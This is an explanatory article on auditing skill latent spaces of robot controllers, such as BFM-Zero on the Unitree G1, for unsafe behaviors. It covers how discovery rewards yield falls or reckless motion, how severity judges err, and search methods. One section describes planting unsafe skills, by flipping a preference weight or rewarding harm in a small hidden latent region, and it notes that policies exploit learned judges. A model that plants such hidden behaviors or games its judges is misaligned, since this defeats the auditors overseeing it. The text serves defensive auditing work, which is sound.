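# Auditing a learned skill latent space for hidden dangerous behaviors

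## What a skill latent space is, and how unsafe skills get into it

A skill latent space is a set of vectors that a trained controller accepts as an extra input, each of which makes the same neural network behave differently. Researchers build such controllers for robots and simulated bodies so that a single network can walk, crouch, turn or get up off the floor without separate training for each. Nobody writes the behaviors down in advance. A training algorithm spreads them over the space, and people find out what a given vector does by running it. Some vectors may produce dangerous behavior that no one has yet seen, and auditing the space means looking for them. (The text files called "skills" that language-model agents load as instructions are a different thing.)

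### The parts, on one walking robot

The example here is the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 motorized joints. Its *state*, s, describes its situation at one instant. *BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the controller on the real robot 64 numbers: the position and velocity of every joint, how fast the trunk is rotating, and which way gravity points. The controller also gets a short history of these readings. An *action*, a, is a set of 29 target positions, one per joint, which the motors try to reach. The controller issues a new set 50 times a second. A *policy* is the rule that picks the action from the state, in this case a neural network. Running the policy from some starting state for, say, 500 steps (ten seconds) produces a *rollout*.

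A *skill-conditioned policy*, π(a|s,z), has one more input, the *skill latent* z. In training, the algorithm draws z at random from a distribution called the *prior*, p(z), usually holds it constant for a whole rollout, and then draws another. *Skill* here means the behavior that the policy shows under one particular z, although many papers use the word for the vector itself. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, write the probability of drawing a latent z and then seeing a rollout τ as a product:

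p(τ,z) = p(z) · p(s₀) · ∏ π(aₜ|sₜ,z) · p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)

The latent is only one of the factors that determine a rollout. The others are the starting state, the policy's own randomness and the physics, so one latent can produce many different rollouts. A latent that makes the G1 turn quickly on an open floor might make it fall if it starts off balance. In *P-BFM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a G1 with a depth camera also responds to terrain, changing its step height, stride, posture and contacts under one fixed latent. A claim that a latent is safe is therefore meaningful only if it states the conditions.

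Some methods define the skill space as a finite list of codes, which an overseer could in principle run one by one. Others draw z from a continuous Gaussian distribution or from the surface of a sphere. *Discovering Mixture Skills for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues) argues that a short list forces unrelated behaviors to share a code, while a single continuous distribution lets qualitatively different behaviors drift and overlap. It proposes learning a mixture of several distributions instead. Overlap between behaviors is a problem for auditors because a harmless skill and a harmful one may lie close together with no border between them.

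### Paying the robot to be recognizable

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, using a number called a reward to score each step. A person usually designs the reward, but in skill discovery the algorithm generates its own.

The best-known version comes from Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, and goes by the acronym DIAYN. It trains two networks side by side. One is the policy. The other is a *discriminator*, q(z|s), which takes a state and guesses which skill latent the policy was using. The reward is

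r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

Suppose the G1 has 50 skills, all equally likely, so p(z) is 1/50. If the discriminator does no better than chance, it gives the true skill a probability of 1/50, the two logarithms cancel, and the reward is zero. If it gives the true skill a probability of 0.9, the reward is about 3.8, close to the maximum of log 50, or about 3.9. The policy learns to put the robot into states that reveal the skill, and the discriminator gets better at identifying the skill from those states.

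That formula has no term for harm. A robot lying on its face is very easy to tell apart from one that is walking, and it earns just as high a reward. In small grid worlds, Eysenbach and colleagues could work out the optimal solution exactly. It divides the states evenly among the skills, and each skill spreads its time over its own share. A hazardous square counts the same as any other, so some skill occupies it at the optimum. Their experiments with simulated bodies were consistent with this. The half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, learned to run at various speeds, flip and fall over. The one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop and dive. The paper's introduction lists face flops among the learned skills, along with running forward.

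Three details of DIAYN add to this. The discriminator is given states but not actions. Eysenbach and colleagues explain this choice with the example of a robot arm holding a cup, where an outside observer cannot tell how hard the arm is gripping if the cup does not move. A gentle grip and a crushing one therefore get the same reward as long as nothing visibly changes. The full objective also rewards each skill for acting as randomly as possible while staying recognizable. Finally, the prior over skills is fixed, so DIAYN keeps sampling all of them, whereas an earlier method that learned its prior ended up sampling only a handful. This helps diversity, but it also gives the falling skills as much practice as the walking ones.

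### Paying the robot to get far away

DIAYN has a weakness that led to a second family of methods. When z is continuous, the discriminator can take the form of a bell curve centered on a guess μ(s), and the reward becomes −½‖z − μ(s)‖² plus a constant. The policy then only has to bring the robot into a state from which z can be read off, and tiny differences will do. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, found that a simulated four-legged "ant" trained this way simply struck different poses on the spot. Their alternative, LSD, uses the reward

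r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

where s′ is the next state and φ is a network that maps each state to a point in the latent space. The reward is large when the robot's step, seen through φ, goes in the direction of z. Left alone, training could inflate φ without limit and collect reward for nothing, so LSD imposes a constraint: ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for every pair of states. Added up over a rollout, the intermediate terms cancel and leave (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) · z, which can never exceed the length of z times the distance between the last state and the first. Past a certain point, earning more requires ending up further from the start.

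METRA keeps the same reward but limits distance in the latent space by the number of time steps between states. It requires ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1 for any two states one time step apart, so the latent distance between any two states never exceeds the smallest number of steps needed to get from one to the other. With a z of length one and a rollout of 500 steps, the total reward is at most 500, and the robot reaches that only if every step moves a distance of 1 along z. Because step counts don't depend on how the state is recorded, the method also works from camera images. Park and colleagues used it to discover ways of moving for a simulated quadruped and humanoid from pixels alone.

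The distance-based rewards also have no term for harm, but their likely failures differ from DIAYN's. A robot lying in a recognizable heap on the floor satisfies DIAYN, while distance-based rewards favor persistent, energetic movement. A fall may reduce the G1's reward, but only because a fallen robot covers less ground, and a full-speed run toward the top of a staircase earns the maximum reward right up to the edge. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues, 2025), which uses a real four-legged robot, says that such rewards give no feedback on whether a behavior is safe, stable or physically feasible, and that the results tend to be overly aggressive or unsafe. *Do's and Don'ts* (2024) lists tripping, rolling and walking into pitfalls or hazardous areas. Both papers make these remarks to motivate a remedy and give no rate alongside them. A study of robot manipulation, covered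 under "Skills in use", did count unsafe skills and found that most unconstrained skills were unsafe.

The remedies add a preference for desirable behavior to the reward. *Do's and Don'ts* trains a network on fewer than eight instruction videos to tell good movements from bad ones, then uses that network as the measure of distance, so the robot is rewarded for covering ground with good movements. Cathomen and colleagues add fixed penalties on joint torques and velocities, along with a "style" reward for a stable posture such as standing still. The weight on the style reward is an input to the policy, and whoever operates the robot can turn it down. Checking every z at one weight would leave the other weights untested, so the space under audit includes the weight as well as z.

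### Turning a reward into a vector

z has a more definite meaning in *forward-backward models*, where each z stands for a reward function and the policy under that z is trained to maximize it. Several recent *behavioral foundation models* use this approach. These are skill-conditioned policies that are pretrained on broad movement data and then prompted through their latent space.

The backward network B(s) turns a state into a vector. The forward network F(s,a,z) summarizes where the robot will spend its time if it takes action a now and follows the policy for z afterwards, with later moments counting for less. Training fits the two networks so that the product F(s,a,z) · B(s′) approximates how much the robot will visit s′, relative to how common s′ is in the training data. After that, computing a latent for a reward, a target pose or a recorded movement requires no further training. Suppose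 someone wants the G1 to stand still with its pelvis above 60 centimeters, and writes a reward r(s) that is high when it does. The matching latent z is the average of r(s)B(s) over a large stored sample of states, and F(s,a,z) · z then estimates the total reward to come. The policy favors actions that make this estimate large. For a target pose, z is B of that pose, and for a recorded movement, z combines B over the next few frames.

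In BFM-Zero, z has 256 entries, and the system rescales it to length √256, so the skill latents lie on a sphere of radius 16 in 256 dimensions. A network of about 32 million parameters turns a point on that sphere, plus the robot's recent readings, into 29 joint targets. Li and colleagues trained BFM-Zero entirely in simulation, guided by 40 recordings of human movement. They also tried latent spaces of 32 to 1,024 dimensions. All those with fewer than 256 performed clearly worse, so an overseer cannot expect developers to shrink the space to make it easier to inspect.

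Unlike the basic DIAYN and METRA rewards, BFM-Zero's training objective includes some penalties related to damage. It adds two terms to F · z. One rewards movement that looks human, and the other combines six penalties, for approaching joint limits, abrupt changes of action, self-contact, badly oriented feet, ankle roll and slipping feet. These penalties mostly protect the robot, and none of them concerns a person standing nearby. Falling isn't penalized either, and training deliberately starts about three in ten rollouts from fallen positions so that the robot learns to get up. The penalties are also weighted terms in a sum, so a latent can still favor a behavior that incurs them.

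In the formula for prompts, z is an average of r(s)B(s), so reversing the sign of the reward reverses the sign of z. Every latent therefore has an exact opposite on the other side of the sphere, whether or not anyone intended it. This follows from the algebra, but Li and colleagues do not discuss it. The opposite of the latent for standing still with the pelvis up, for example, is a point where the objective favors anything except standing still with the pelvis up. How well the trained policy does this would have to be tested, since the human-likeness and penalty terms work against it and training may rarely have covered that point.

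An experiment in the same paper shows the risk of auditing only in simulation. When Li and colleagues trained a version without the penalties, its simulator scores stayed very similar and in some cases improved. On the real G1 robot, this version was highly unstable because it used large control inputs that the simulator does not model accurately and placed its feet less precisely.

### Motion recordings and diffusion noise

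A skill latent space can also be learned mainly from recordings of people moving. *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes several such systems. ASE (adversarial skill embeddings) learns a latent space from unstructured motion clips by combining imitation with skill discovery. Its successor, CALM, gives finer control over which motion a latent produces. MaskedMimic first trains a controller to track complete reference motions, then distills it into a second policy that fills in a full-body movement from partial instructions, such as a few keyframes or a line of text.

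Imitation keeps the robot closer to things that people do, which removes much of the flailing that pure discovery allows, but it does not remove danger. Yuan and colleagues warn that models trained on large, weakly curated motion datasets may pick up unsafe behavior unintentionally. The largest dataset they list has 163,800 clips and runs to 240 hours, far more than a small team will watch carefully. Some clips are a problem even when the curation is good. For example, BFM-Zero can reproduce fighting moves on the real G1. Whether an accurately imitated punch hurts anyone depends on who is standing in front of the robot, which the motion data do not record.

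Diffusion policies also have a skill latent, although their designers did not set out to build one. Such a policy learns from demonstrations to turn random noise into an action through a series of denoising steps. In the common deterministic variants, the state and the starting noise w determine the action. In *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025) train a small second policy to choose w instead of drawing it at random. Their method needs no access to the original network's weights, and in some cases it raised a real robot's success rate from 20% to 90% in fewer than 50 episodes.

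The system picks a new noise vector w at each decision, whereas the other latents last longer, so a behavior corresponds to a whole sequence of noise vectors. As with the other latents, what training establishes depends on the prior. The actions are trained to match the demonstrators' only when w comes from the standard Gaussian, and Wagenmaker and colleagues point out that the match need not hold when w is chosen some other way. Their method chooses w to make a robot better at its task. A second policy with a badly written reward could instead choose w in a way that produces harmful actions, even if all the demonstrations were safe. A diffusion policy, unlike certain invertible models, may have actions that no choice of noise can reach, which is somewhat reassuring, but the unreachable actions are not necessarily the harmful ones.

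### Why the unsafe skills stay hidden

In most cases, hidden skills are unlabeled rather than deliberately concealed, because training doesn't name the points in the latent space. Plots of BFM-Zero's latents show similar movements clustering together, but the names on such plots come from the recordings that people fed in, and a point that matches no recording has no name. The space is also continuous, so nobody can check every point individually. *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (Rho, Li and colleagues, 2024) notes that even picking the best skill for a known task is hard in a continuous space, and that only a narrow region of all possible skills is meaningful to people. It uses a language model to describe each state and rewards the robot for changing the description, which steers discovery toward that region.

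People who use these models rarely pick latent vectors at random. They supply a pose, a movement or a reward, and a formula converts it into a latent, so they see only the parts of the space that such prompts map to. The main evaluation of BFM-Zero used 24 reward functions, 31 target poses and two collections of recorded motions as prompts. For a separate analysis, Li and colleagues drew 1,000 latents at random, ran each for ten seconds and measured how far the movement lay from the nearest training clip. The distance they used is roughly the effort of reshaping one set of poses into the other. It is about 0.6 when the model imitates a clip on request, but for the random latents it ranged from 1.0 to 2.2, most often around 1.5. Most random points on the sphere therefore produce movements noticeably unlike anything in the training recordings. Li and colleagues present this as evidence of diversity,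 which it is, but it also means that reviewing the recordings reveals rather little about most of the space.

Ordinary prompting can also miss skills that the policy has. With 1,024 dimensions, the usual formula gave poor latents for some commands to walk sideways or backward, and a tester might well have concluded that the model lacked the ability. Li and colleagues then searched the latent space directly and found points where the same network matched or beat the smaller models. A dangerous skill could go unnoticed in the same way.

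### Accidental and planted skills

The unsafe skills described so far arise by accident, because the objective left harm out or penalized it too lightly. Someone can also create them deliberately. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) adds human preferences to the discovery reward, with a weight α that sets how strongly they count. A positive α steers the robot's skills toward what people prefer. The paper reports that a negative α can lead to skills contrary to human values, and it recommends that future users always keep α positive. Producing harmful skills this way requires changing only the sign of α, not the data or the algorithm. Swapping the good and bad videos in *Do's and Don'ts* would presumably have a similar effect.

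Reversing a sign shifts the whole space, so a few random rollouts might well expose it. A more careful saboteur with control over training could reward harm only when z falls inside one small region and leave every other skill unchanged. Accidental and planted unsafe skills therefore call for different searches. An auditor can partly predict the accidental ones from the training formula, such as falls from DIAYN and reckless speed from METRA. The auditor has no such hint for a planted skill, which the saboteur could have put where prompts and random draws almost never reach.

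## What an audit measures

An auditor must first choose what counts as dangerous, which states the robot starts from, how long each rollout lasts and how to pick the latents. Changing any of these choices can change the result even if the network stays the same.

Suppose an auditor of the G1 calls a rollout unsafe if the trunk touches the floor. If the auditor used BFM-Zero's training starts, some of which are fallen positions, many rollouts would count as unsafe before the robot had done anything. The result also depends on rollout length, since a skill that walks the robot slowly into a wall four meters away may pass a five-second test but fail a twenty-second one.

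Once the auditor has made these choices, each latent has a definite chance of producing an unsafe rollout:

f(z) = P( S(τ) > c | z )

Here τ is the rollout, S is the severity score and c is the threshold where danger begins. The probability is taken over everything about the rollout that z does not determine. If nothing else varies, f(z) is either 0 or 1. Otherwise it can lie in between, and a few safe rollouts are only weak evidence that z is safe. If f(z) = 0.05, for example, twenty independent rollouts will all be safe 36% of the time.

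### Three questions about the same space

Engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars in simulation already separate several goals. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, list three: finding any disturbance that makes the system fail, finding the most likely one, and estimating the probability of failure. Their disturbances come from the environment, such as the movements of another car. In a skill audit the latent can play that part, which leads to three questions:

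- Does the space contain any unsafe skill? That is, does f(z) exceed an agreed cut-off for at least one z?
- How often does a latent drawn from the prior give an unsafe rollout? This is the average of f(z) over the prior, written E[f(z)] with z drawn from p(z).
- How often do the latents in actual use give an unsafe rollout? This is the same average, taken over the latents that the high-level controller sends.

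The answers can be very different. A single unsafe point in a continuous space has probability zero under the prior, yet a controller could send that point on every call. One random latent in a hundred might also be unsafe without anyone being hurt, if the controller uses only a dozen latents and all of them are harmless. An auditor worried about sabotage will care most about whether an unsafe skill exists. For accidental harm, the two averages are better guides to how much trouble to expect. The average over the prior is the easiest to measure, since the auditor can draw as many latents from p(z) as the computing budget allows. The average over the latents in use is harder to measure because it depends on a controller that may not exist yet and that can drift toward unsafe latents, as "Skills in use" explains.

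If the cut-off is zero, one unsafe rollout is enough to show that an unsafe skill exists. Showing that there are no unsafe skills requires a proof, however many safe rollouts the audit collects. It is also useful to look for the most likely failure, which under a Gaussian prior is the unsafe latent closest to the origin, called the mildest unsafe skill below.

### Who decides that a rollout was dangerous

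The most exact judge is a coded limit, a rule that a program checks against quantities logged by the simulator. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, wrote such rules for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. The limits include 200 newtons of contact force, 5 millimeters of movement for an object that the robot should leave alone, and 15 degrees of tilt for an object it is carrying. They come from safety standards, hardware limits and earlier benchmarks, so the behavior of the tested models did not influence them. Fan and colleagues then rescored the same recorded rollouts with stricter and looser force limits:

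| Force limit | Unsafe rollouts, tabletop tasks | Unsafe rollouts, kitchen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 N | 39.1% | 73.7% |
| 200 N | 21.9% | 50.9% |
| 500 N | 13.0% | 23.2% |

The robots behaved identically in every row. The ranking of the models also changed, and at 500 newtons none of the five test suites kept the same model as its sole safest.

A coded limit is also only as reliable as the simulator. The simulator in this study computes contact forces once per time step, which smooths out brief impacts and makes their measured size depend partly on the software. When Fan and colleagues counted a force violation only if it lasted at least two control steps, or a tenth of a second, 64% of the force violations in the tabletop tasks disappeared, though some of those may have been real blows. Simple counts ignore severity. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) points out that the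 widely used collision rate treats every collision as equal, so a brush against a table leg counts as much as a punch.

A robot that does nothing also satisfies most coded limits. Fan and colleagues found that this hardly affected their results, but a skill latent space may well contain many latents under which the robot just stands still. These would lower the average danger without making any other skill safer. The auditor also has to decide whether a robot lowering itself to the floor is lying down or falling, because a skill found by DIAYN or METRA has no stated purpose. Fan and colleagues avoid this problem because each of their tasks does have one, so they can drop the tilt limit when the task is to slide a bottle into a wine rack.

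People can review rollouts on video, and on clear-cut harms they agree well with a program that applies coded rules. In *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), a benchmark of household hazards, the majority of three reviewers agreed with the program on 98 of 100 episodes. One of the two disputes involved a wine bottle sticking out a few millimeters over the edge of a cabinet, which the program could measure but the reviewers could hardly see. Other judgments are harder. In *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), two people labeled every video of unsafe robot behavior, and 238 videos had to be relabeled because their labels differed too much on the type of event or its timing. In *Describe-Then-Act* (2026), ten annotators with PhD-level backgrounds saw images from before and after a robot's action, along with a generated description. Their majority verdict matched the ground truth 69.5% of the time, compared with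 72.1% for a learned model.

Asking a general-purpose AI model to review the rollouts is cheaper, but the model's mistakes can be mostly false alarms or mostly missed hazards. *WAtcher* (2026) tested ten such models without special training. One set of questions paired a hazardous cut with a safe one that differed only in the position of the person's hand. Eight of the ten models caught every hazardous cut, but seven of those eight also flagged at least 86% of the safe cuts because they were reacting to the knife. The eighth, Gemini 4 Argon, flagged 14% of the safe cuts. Seven of the ten models missed every case of a mug hitting a rack.

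Learned judges are also less reliable when something optimizes against them. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2022) note in *ASE* that policies trained against a fixed discriminator often exploit its quirks and move unnaturally, although the pretrained skills in their own system largely prevented this. Similarly, an auditor who searches for the latents with the highest learned severity scores may find latents whose severity the judge overestimates.

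When danger is rare, false alarms can far outnumber real cases. *SafeStage* (2026) compared its coded judges with human reviewers on 240 rollouts. The reviewers agreed with 95.8% of the judges' "unsafe" verdicts, and the judges caught 98.8% of the rollouts that the reviewers called unsafe. The judges also flagged seven of the 78 rollouts that the reviewers considered safe, a false alarm rate of 9%. (Some of the seven may be the reviewers' errors, since brief contacts are hard to see on video.) Suppose that three random skills in a million are unsafe. A judge with a 9% false alarm rate would flag about 90,000 safe skills along with those three. The rate on random skills could be much lower, because the benchmark's scenes are built around hazards, but even one false alarm per thousand safe skills would produce about 1,000 false alarms. An auditor would need to recheck the flagged rollouts with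 a stricter judge before reporting how many skills are unsafe.

### How a definition can produce 100%

In *ROBOSHACKLES*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen robot models on 1,200 scenes where following the instruction would injure someone or create a hazard such as a fire or an overflowing sink. They made the scenes by editing real robot footage and generating video from it. Each model received one image and an instruction and predicted a short series of actions. The only safe response was to stay still, so a response counted as unsafe if any of the first six numbers in any predicted action was larger than 0.01 in absolute value. Ten models responded unsafely to every scene, and the other three did so in 99.92%, 98.92% and 95.67% of scenes.

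These figures show that the models almost never freeze. They do not distinguish a robot that stabs a hand from one that pulls the knife away, because nobody executed the actions. Every test scene was hazardous, so a model that moves in every scene, safe or not, would also score 100%. The limit of 0.01 applies to raw output numbers, which mean different things on different robots. The G1's actions, for example, are target joint positions, so standing still can require numbers well away from zero. Freezing also isn't always safe, since a two-legged robot may fall over if it stops mid-step.

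Vo and Phung (2026), in *Beyond Behaviour*, applied a different criterion to frames from the same videos. They reconstructed the distance between the gripper and the danger and checked whether the model's first action would shorten it. All three models they tested mostly moved toward the danger, so the alarming result does not come entirely from the strict rule. On videos from HomeSafe-Bench, however, one model moved toward the danger, away from it and sideways about equally often. The rule against moving would put all these responses in the same category. Vo and Phung also caution that they had no comparison with calm scenes, so a gripper heading for a hazard may simply be heading for the object it would normally pick up.

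The model π0.5 appears both here and in the study by Fan and colleagues. Its unsafe rate is 100% under the rule against moving. Under the coded limits, the rate is 22.4% in tabletop tasks and 48.8% in kitchen tasks. The scenes and trained versions also differ, so the definitions don't explain the whole gap. Still, comparing these rates requires knowing how each study defined danger. When Yin and colleagues trained another model to output zeros in hazardous scenes, its unsafe rate fell from 98.92% to 9.67%, and its success on one set of ordinary tasks fell from 73.7% to 64.1%. In a skill latent space, the rule against moving would label nearly every skill unsafe, since most skills exist to make the robot move.

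### Latents outside the prior

Training covers only the latents that the prior tends to produce, but the network will accept any vector of the right dimension. When Peng and colleagues designed ASE, they worried that a high-level controller would pick latents far from the origin, which a Gaussian prior allows, and produce unnatural motion. They put the latents on a sphere instead. The controller can output any vector, but the system divides it by its length before the policy receives it, so the policy never sees a latent at an unfamiliar distance from the origin. BFM-Zero's rescaling to radius 16 has the same effect.

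In *LoRN*, Liu, Anwar and colleagues (2026) measured what happens without such a safeguard in diffusion-type robot policies. They multiplied the ordinary Gaussian starting noise by a factor and recorded how often the robot still succeeded at its task. Cosmos3-Edge failed whenever the factor was below 0.95 or above 1.05, while DreamZero-14B kept working from 0.1 to 1.2 and failed by 1.5.

Geometry helps explain the narrow band. A Gaussian vector with N entries has a length close to √N, with a relative spread of about 1/√(2N). The spread is 13% for 28 entries but 0.1% for the 506,880 entries of Cosmos3-Edge's video noise, so practically all the noise the model was trained on had nearly the same length. DreamZero-14B's noise has 112,640 entries and a spread of about 0.2%, yet that model tolerates noise at a tenth of the usual length, so the band has to be measured for each model. The noise-steering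 method of Wagenmaker and colleagues, applied unchanged to Cosmos3-Edge's video noise, produced vectors at 0.003 times the usual length, and the robot never succeeded.

Liu and colleagues measured task success rather than harm, and noise rather than skill latents, so their numbers do not carry over directly, but an auditor can use their method of stretching and shrinking latents to find where behavior breaks down. The result also suggests that whether an unsafe skill exists depends on which latents count. If every possible vector counts, the answer is probably yes for any policy, because some extremely large input will make the robot flail. The question becomes useful once the auditor states which latents the system allows and checks that the code enforces that limit.

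### A sixteen-dimensional example

It is easier to compare audit methods on a case with a known answer. Suppose that a latent has sixteen coordinates, each drawn independently from a standard Gaussian. In place of a simulated robot, a formula gives the severity:

S(z) = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z₁₆) / 4

A latent z is dangerous when S(z) is above 4.5. Nothing else is random, so f(z) is 1 above that threshold and 0 otherwise.

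The sum of sixteen standard Gaussians has a standard deviation of 4, so dividing by 4 makes the severity a standard Gaussian. The chance that it exceeds 4.5 is about 3.4 in a million. A robot fleet that makes a million skill calls a day, with latents drawn from the prior, would make about three unsafe calls a day on average. A test of 1,000 random latents, the number that Li and colleagues drew from BFM-Zero, would have roughly a 1 in 300 chance of including an unsafe one.

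The mildest unsafe skill has all sixteen coordinates at 1.125, right at the threshold, since 16 × 1.125 / 4 = 4.5. A standard Gaussian exceeds 1.125 about 13% of the time, so no single coordinate is unusual. The latent's length is 4.5, against a typical length of 4, and about one random draw in five is longer. The latent is unusual because all sixteen coordinates are shifted in the same direction, which a check on each coordinate or on the length would miss. A length limit would catch more of the unsafe latents that turn up by chance, because those are usually about 6 long. They have to reach 4.5 along the diagonal, and the other fifteen directions add to their length.

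The number of unsafe skills in the example also depends on which latents the system accepts. The severity equals the length of z times the cosine of its angle to the diagonal, so it can never exceed the length. If the system rescaled every latent to length 4, no unsafe skill would remain. A real robot's severity is unlikely to depend on length so simply, and rescaling could just as easily leave the danger unchanged.

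A second version of the example, the *needle*, has the same unsafe latents and therefore the same probability of drawing one. Its severity is 0 for every latent up to the threshold and 5 beyond it. All three audit questions have the same answers, but the scores of safe latents no longer help the auditor find the unsafe ones. In the original version, the highest severity among 1,000 random latents is typically about 3.2, and comparing high scores with low ones shows which direction leads to danger. In the needle version, almost every sample of 1,000 latents scores all zeros.

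An auditor's choice of score can accidentally make a dangerous behavior hard for a search to find, as a saboteur might do on purpose. Fan and colleagues' Violation Severity Index, which grades how badly a rollout breaks a limit, is 0 for every rollout that stays within the limits, so a contact of 199 newtons scores the same as one of 10. They also compute the margin to each limit, which distinguishes the two contacts. Corso and colleagues recommend this margin as a natural guide for a search. When the limit is on force, though, the margin may change too late to help, because force stays at zero until the robot touches something. The distance between the robot's hand and the nearest person starts shrinking well before contact, so a score based on it would guide the search earlier.

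## Looking at the skills: plots, traversals and labels

The simplest way to find out what a skill latent does is to run it and watch. An auditor might sample 300 latents from the prior, run each one for ten seconds from the same starting state, holding the latent constant, and plot all the paths together. If the paths spread out, the latents produce different movements. The auditor should watch a video of any path that goes somewhere odd.

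Plotting the paths that agents take can reveal differences that are not visible in their scores. In *Beyond Rewards* (2022), Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues trained three simulated agents fifty times on a task that rewarded each agent for climbing any of three equally distant hills. Two runs ended with similar total rewards, but the plotted paths showed agents heading for different hills. The choice of what to plot matters too. A floor plan of the G1's route leaves out its arms, so a skill that swings a fist at head height while walking would look like any other walk.

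### Three hundred noise vectors

*You've Got a Golden Ticket* (Patil, Biza and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of picture for robot policies that turn random noise into actions. Instead of sampling fresh noise for every decision, Patil and colleagues reused one noise vector for the whole rollout, so it acted like a constant skill latent. They call each vector a lottery ticket, and one that performs better than fresh noise a golden ticket.

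In one simulated task, a robot has to reach a finish line without hitting any of three rows of obstacles. The demonstrations covered two kinds of route. When Patil and colleagues plotted the rollouts of 300 random tickets, the plot also showed other routes, and a few tickets followed one that had no support in the demonstrations. Reviewing every demonstration would not have revealed it. The route isn't dangerous, and they even treat it as something a user might want to select, but a dangerous one could arise in the same way.

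Patil and colleagues then compared tickets with fresh noise on 51 tasks, four of them on a real robot arm. For each task, they tried between six and 5,000 tickets and retested the best one from new starting situations. It beat fresh noise on 46 tasks and matched it on three more. Success at picking up a cube in simulation rose from 38.5% to 96%, and average success on the four real tasks rose from 57.5% to 88.5%.

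The bad tickets are more interesting to an auditor. On the real arm, the policy picked up a block 80% of the time with fresh noise. Patil and colleagues tried only six tickets on this task, and one of them succeeded in 2 of 50 attempts. Tests with fresh noise would suggest that the robot is fairly reliable and would not reveal that one constant vector makes it fail almost every time. An average over the noise can therefore hide extreme behavior at single points. These experiments measured success and speed, so they don't show how often a fixed vector causes harm.

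A ticket's effect also depends on the task. One vector had a 100% success rate on one of ten related tasks and 0% on four of the others, where fresh noise had success rates between 52% and 86%.

The smaller the share of the space that produces a behavior, the more random samples it takes to see it. Patil and colleagues found that 2.5% of 200 random tickets beat fresh noise on a task with 28 noise dimensions, while more than half did on a task with 1,600. Random sampling can therefore work in a high-dimensional space, but it fails when the behavior is rare. In the sixteen-dimensional example, 1,000 random skills contain 0.003 unsafe ones on average, so an auditor would need to run nearly 300,000 to expect one. Watching each for ten seconds would take 34 days without a break.

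### One coordinate at a time

In a *traversal*, the auditor changes a latent in small, regular steps instead of drawing latents at random. The auditor starts from one latent, often the zero vector, sets its first coordinate to −3, −2 and so on up to 3 while keeping the others fixed, and runs each version from the same state. The auditor then does the same with the next coordinate. If the latents have to lie on a sphere, the auditor also rescales each one after changing it.

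For BFM-Zero, trying seven values for each of 256 coordinates would produce 1,792 rollouts, or five hours of video. The videos may be hard to interpret because a single coordinate need not mean anything. In a forward-backward model, rotating F, B and z together does not change the products F · B and F · z, so training on those products does not favor matching one coordinate to speed and another to posture.

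In the sixteen-dimensional example, a skill is dangerous when its coordinates add up to more than 18, and a traversal can fall far short of that. If fifteen coordinates are zero, the remaining one must pass 18, but the usual range ends at 3, where the severity is only 0.75 against a threshold of 4.5. A two-coordinate slice, which tries every combination of two coordinates on a grid, would have to reach 9 in each. Starting from a random latent helps only a little. Even if the other fifteen coordinates add up to two standard deviations above average, the last one still has to exceed 10. The mildest unsafe skill is much closer to the origin, but reaching it means moving all sixteen coordinates together.

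A traversal is more useful if the auditor records the severity score as well as watching the behavior. In the original version of the example, severity rises by 0.25 for each unit of any coordinate. All sixteen graphs therefore have the same slope, and together the slopes give the diagonal direction toward the unsafe skills. In the needle version, every graph is flat at zero.

A traversal may also show no change because the latent has lost the information that distinguishes one way of acting from another. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) analyzed policies that use a latent to learn from demonstrations. Training usually includes a penalty that pulls the latents for individual demonstrations toward the prior, and the latent loses this information if the penalty is too strong. A weaker penalty can preserve it, but some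 behaviors may then correspond to latents that the prior rarely produces, and random sampling will tend to miss them.

### Between two known skills

Interpolation starts from two latents whose behavior the auditor already knows and tries the points between them. On a sphere, the usual method follows the shortest arc:

z(t) = [ sin((1 − t)θ) · z₀ + sin(tθ) · z₁ ] / sin θ

Here θ is the angle between the latents z₀ and z₁, and t runs from 0 to 1. The formula keeps every interpolated point at the same distance from the center as z₀ and z₁. It is undefined when z₀ and z₁ are exact opposites, because sin θ is then zero and infinitely many shortest arcs connect them.

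Li and colleagues gave BFM-Zero the midpoints (t = 0.5) of arcs between pairs of latents, in simulation and on the real G1. The robot produced recognizable in-between movements without further training. This is good evidence that parts of the space are orderly, although it comes from chosen pairs and only one point on each arc.

*Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (Zeng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested the latents around known ones more systematically. Its G1 controller turns each upcoming target pose into a latent on a sphere, so a movement becomes a path of latents. The researchers rotated every latent in a random direction, by amounts from 0 to 20, and counted a run as successful if no tracked body part strayed more than half a meter from its target. At the largest rotation, success fell from 97.2% to 96.5% on one test set and from 98.4% to 94.0% on another.

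The controller tolerates random noise well, though failures on the second test set rose from 1.6% to 6%. Random directions are also a mild test, because in 256 dimensions a random direction typically has only about one sixteenth of its length along any particular direction. A harmful direction could therefore exist close to a known latent and hardly affect these averages.

The noise vectors in the Golden Ticket study are less orderly. Patil and colleagues note that nearby vectors can produce substantially different actions, which is one reason they search without gradients. Datres and colleagues offer an explanation. Suppose that demonstrators always steered a robot arm left or right around an obstacle, and that the policy turns noise into actions continuously. As the noise moves from a vector that produces "left" to one that produces "right", the action must pass through the actions in between.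 If it changes gradually, a wide band of noise vectors sends the arm toward the obstacle, which no demonstrator ever did. The policy can narrow that band by changing the action more sharply, but then nearby vectors produce very different actions.

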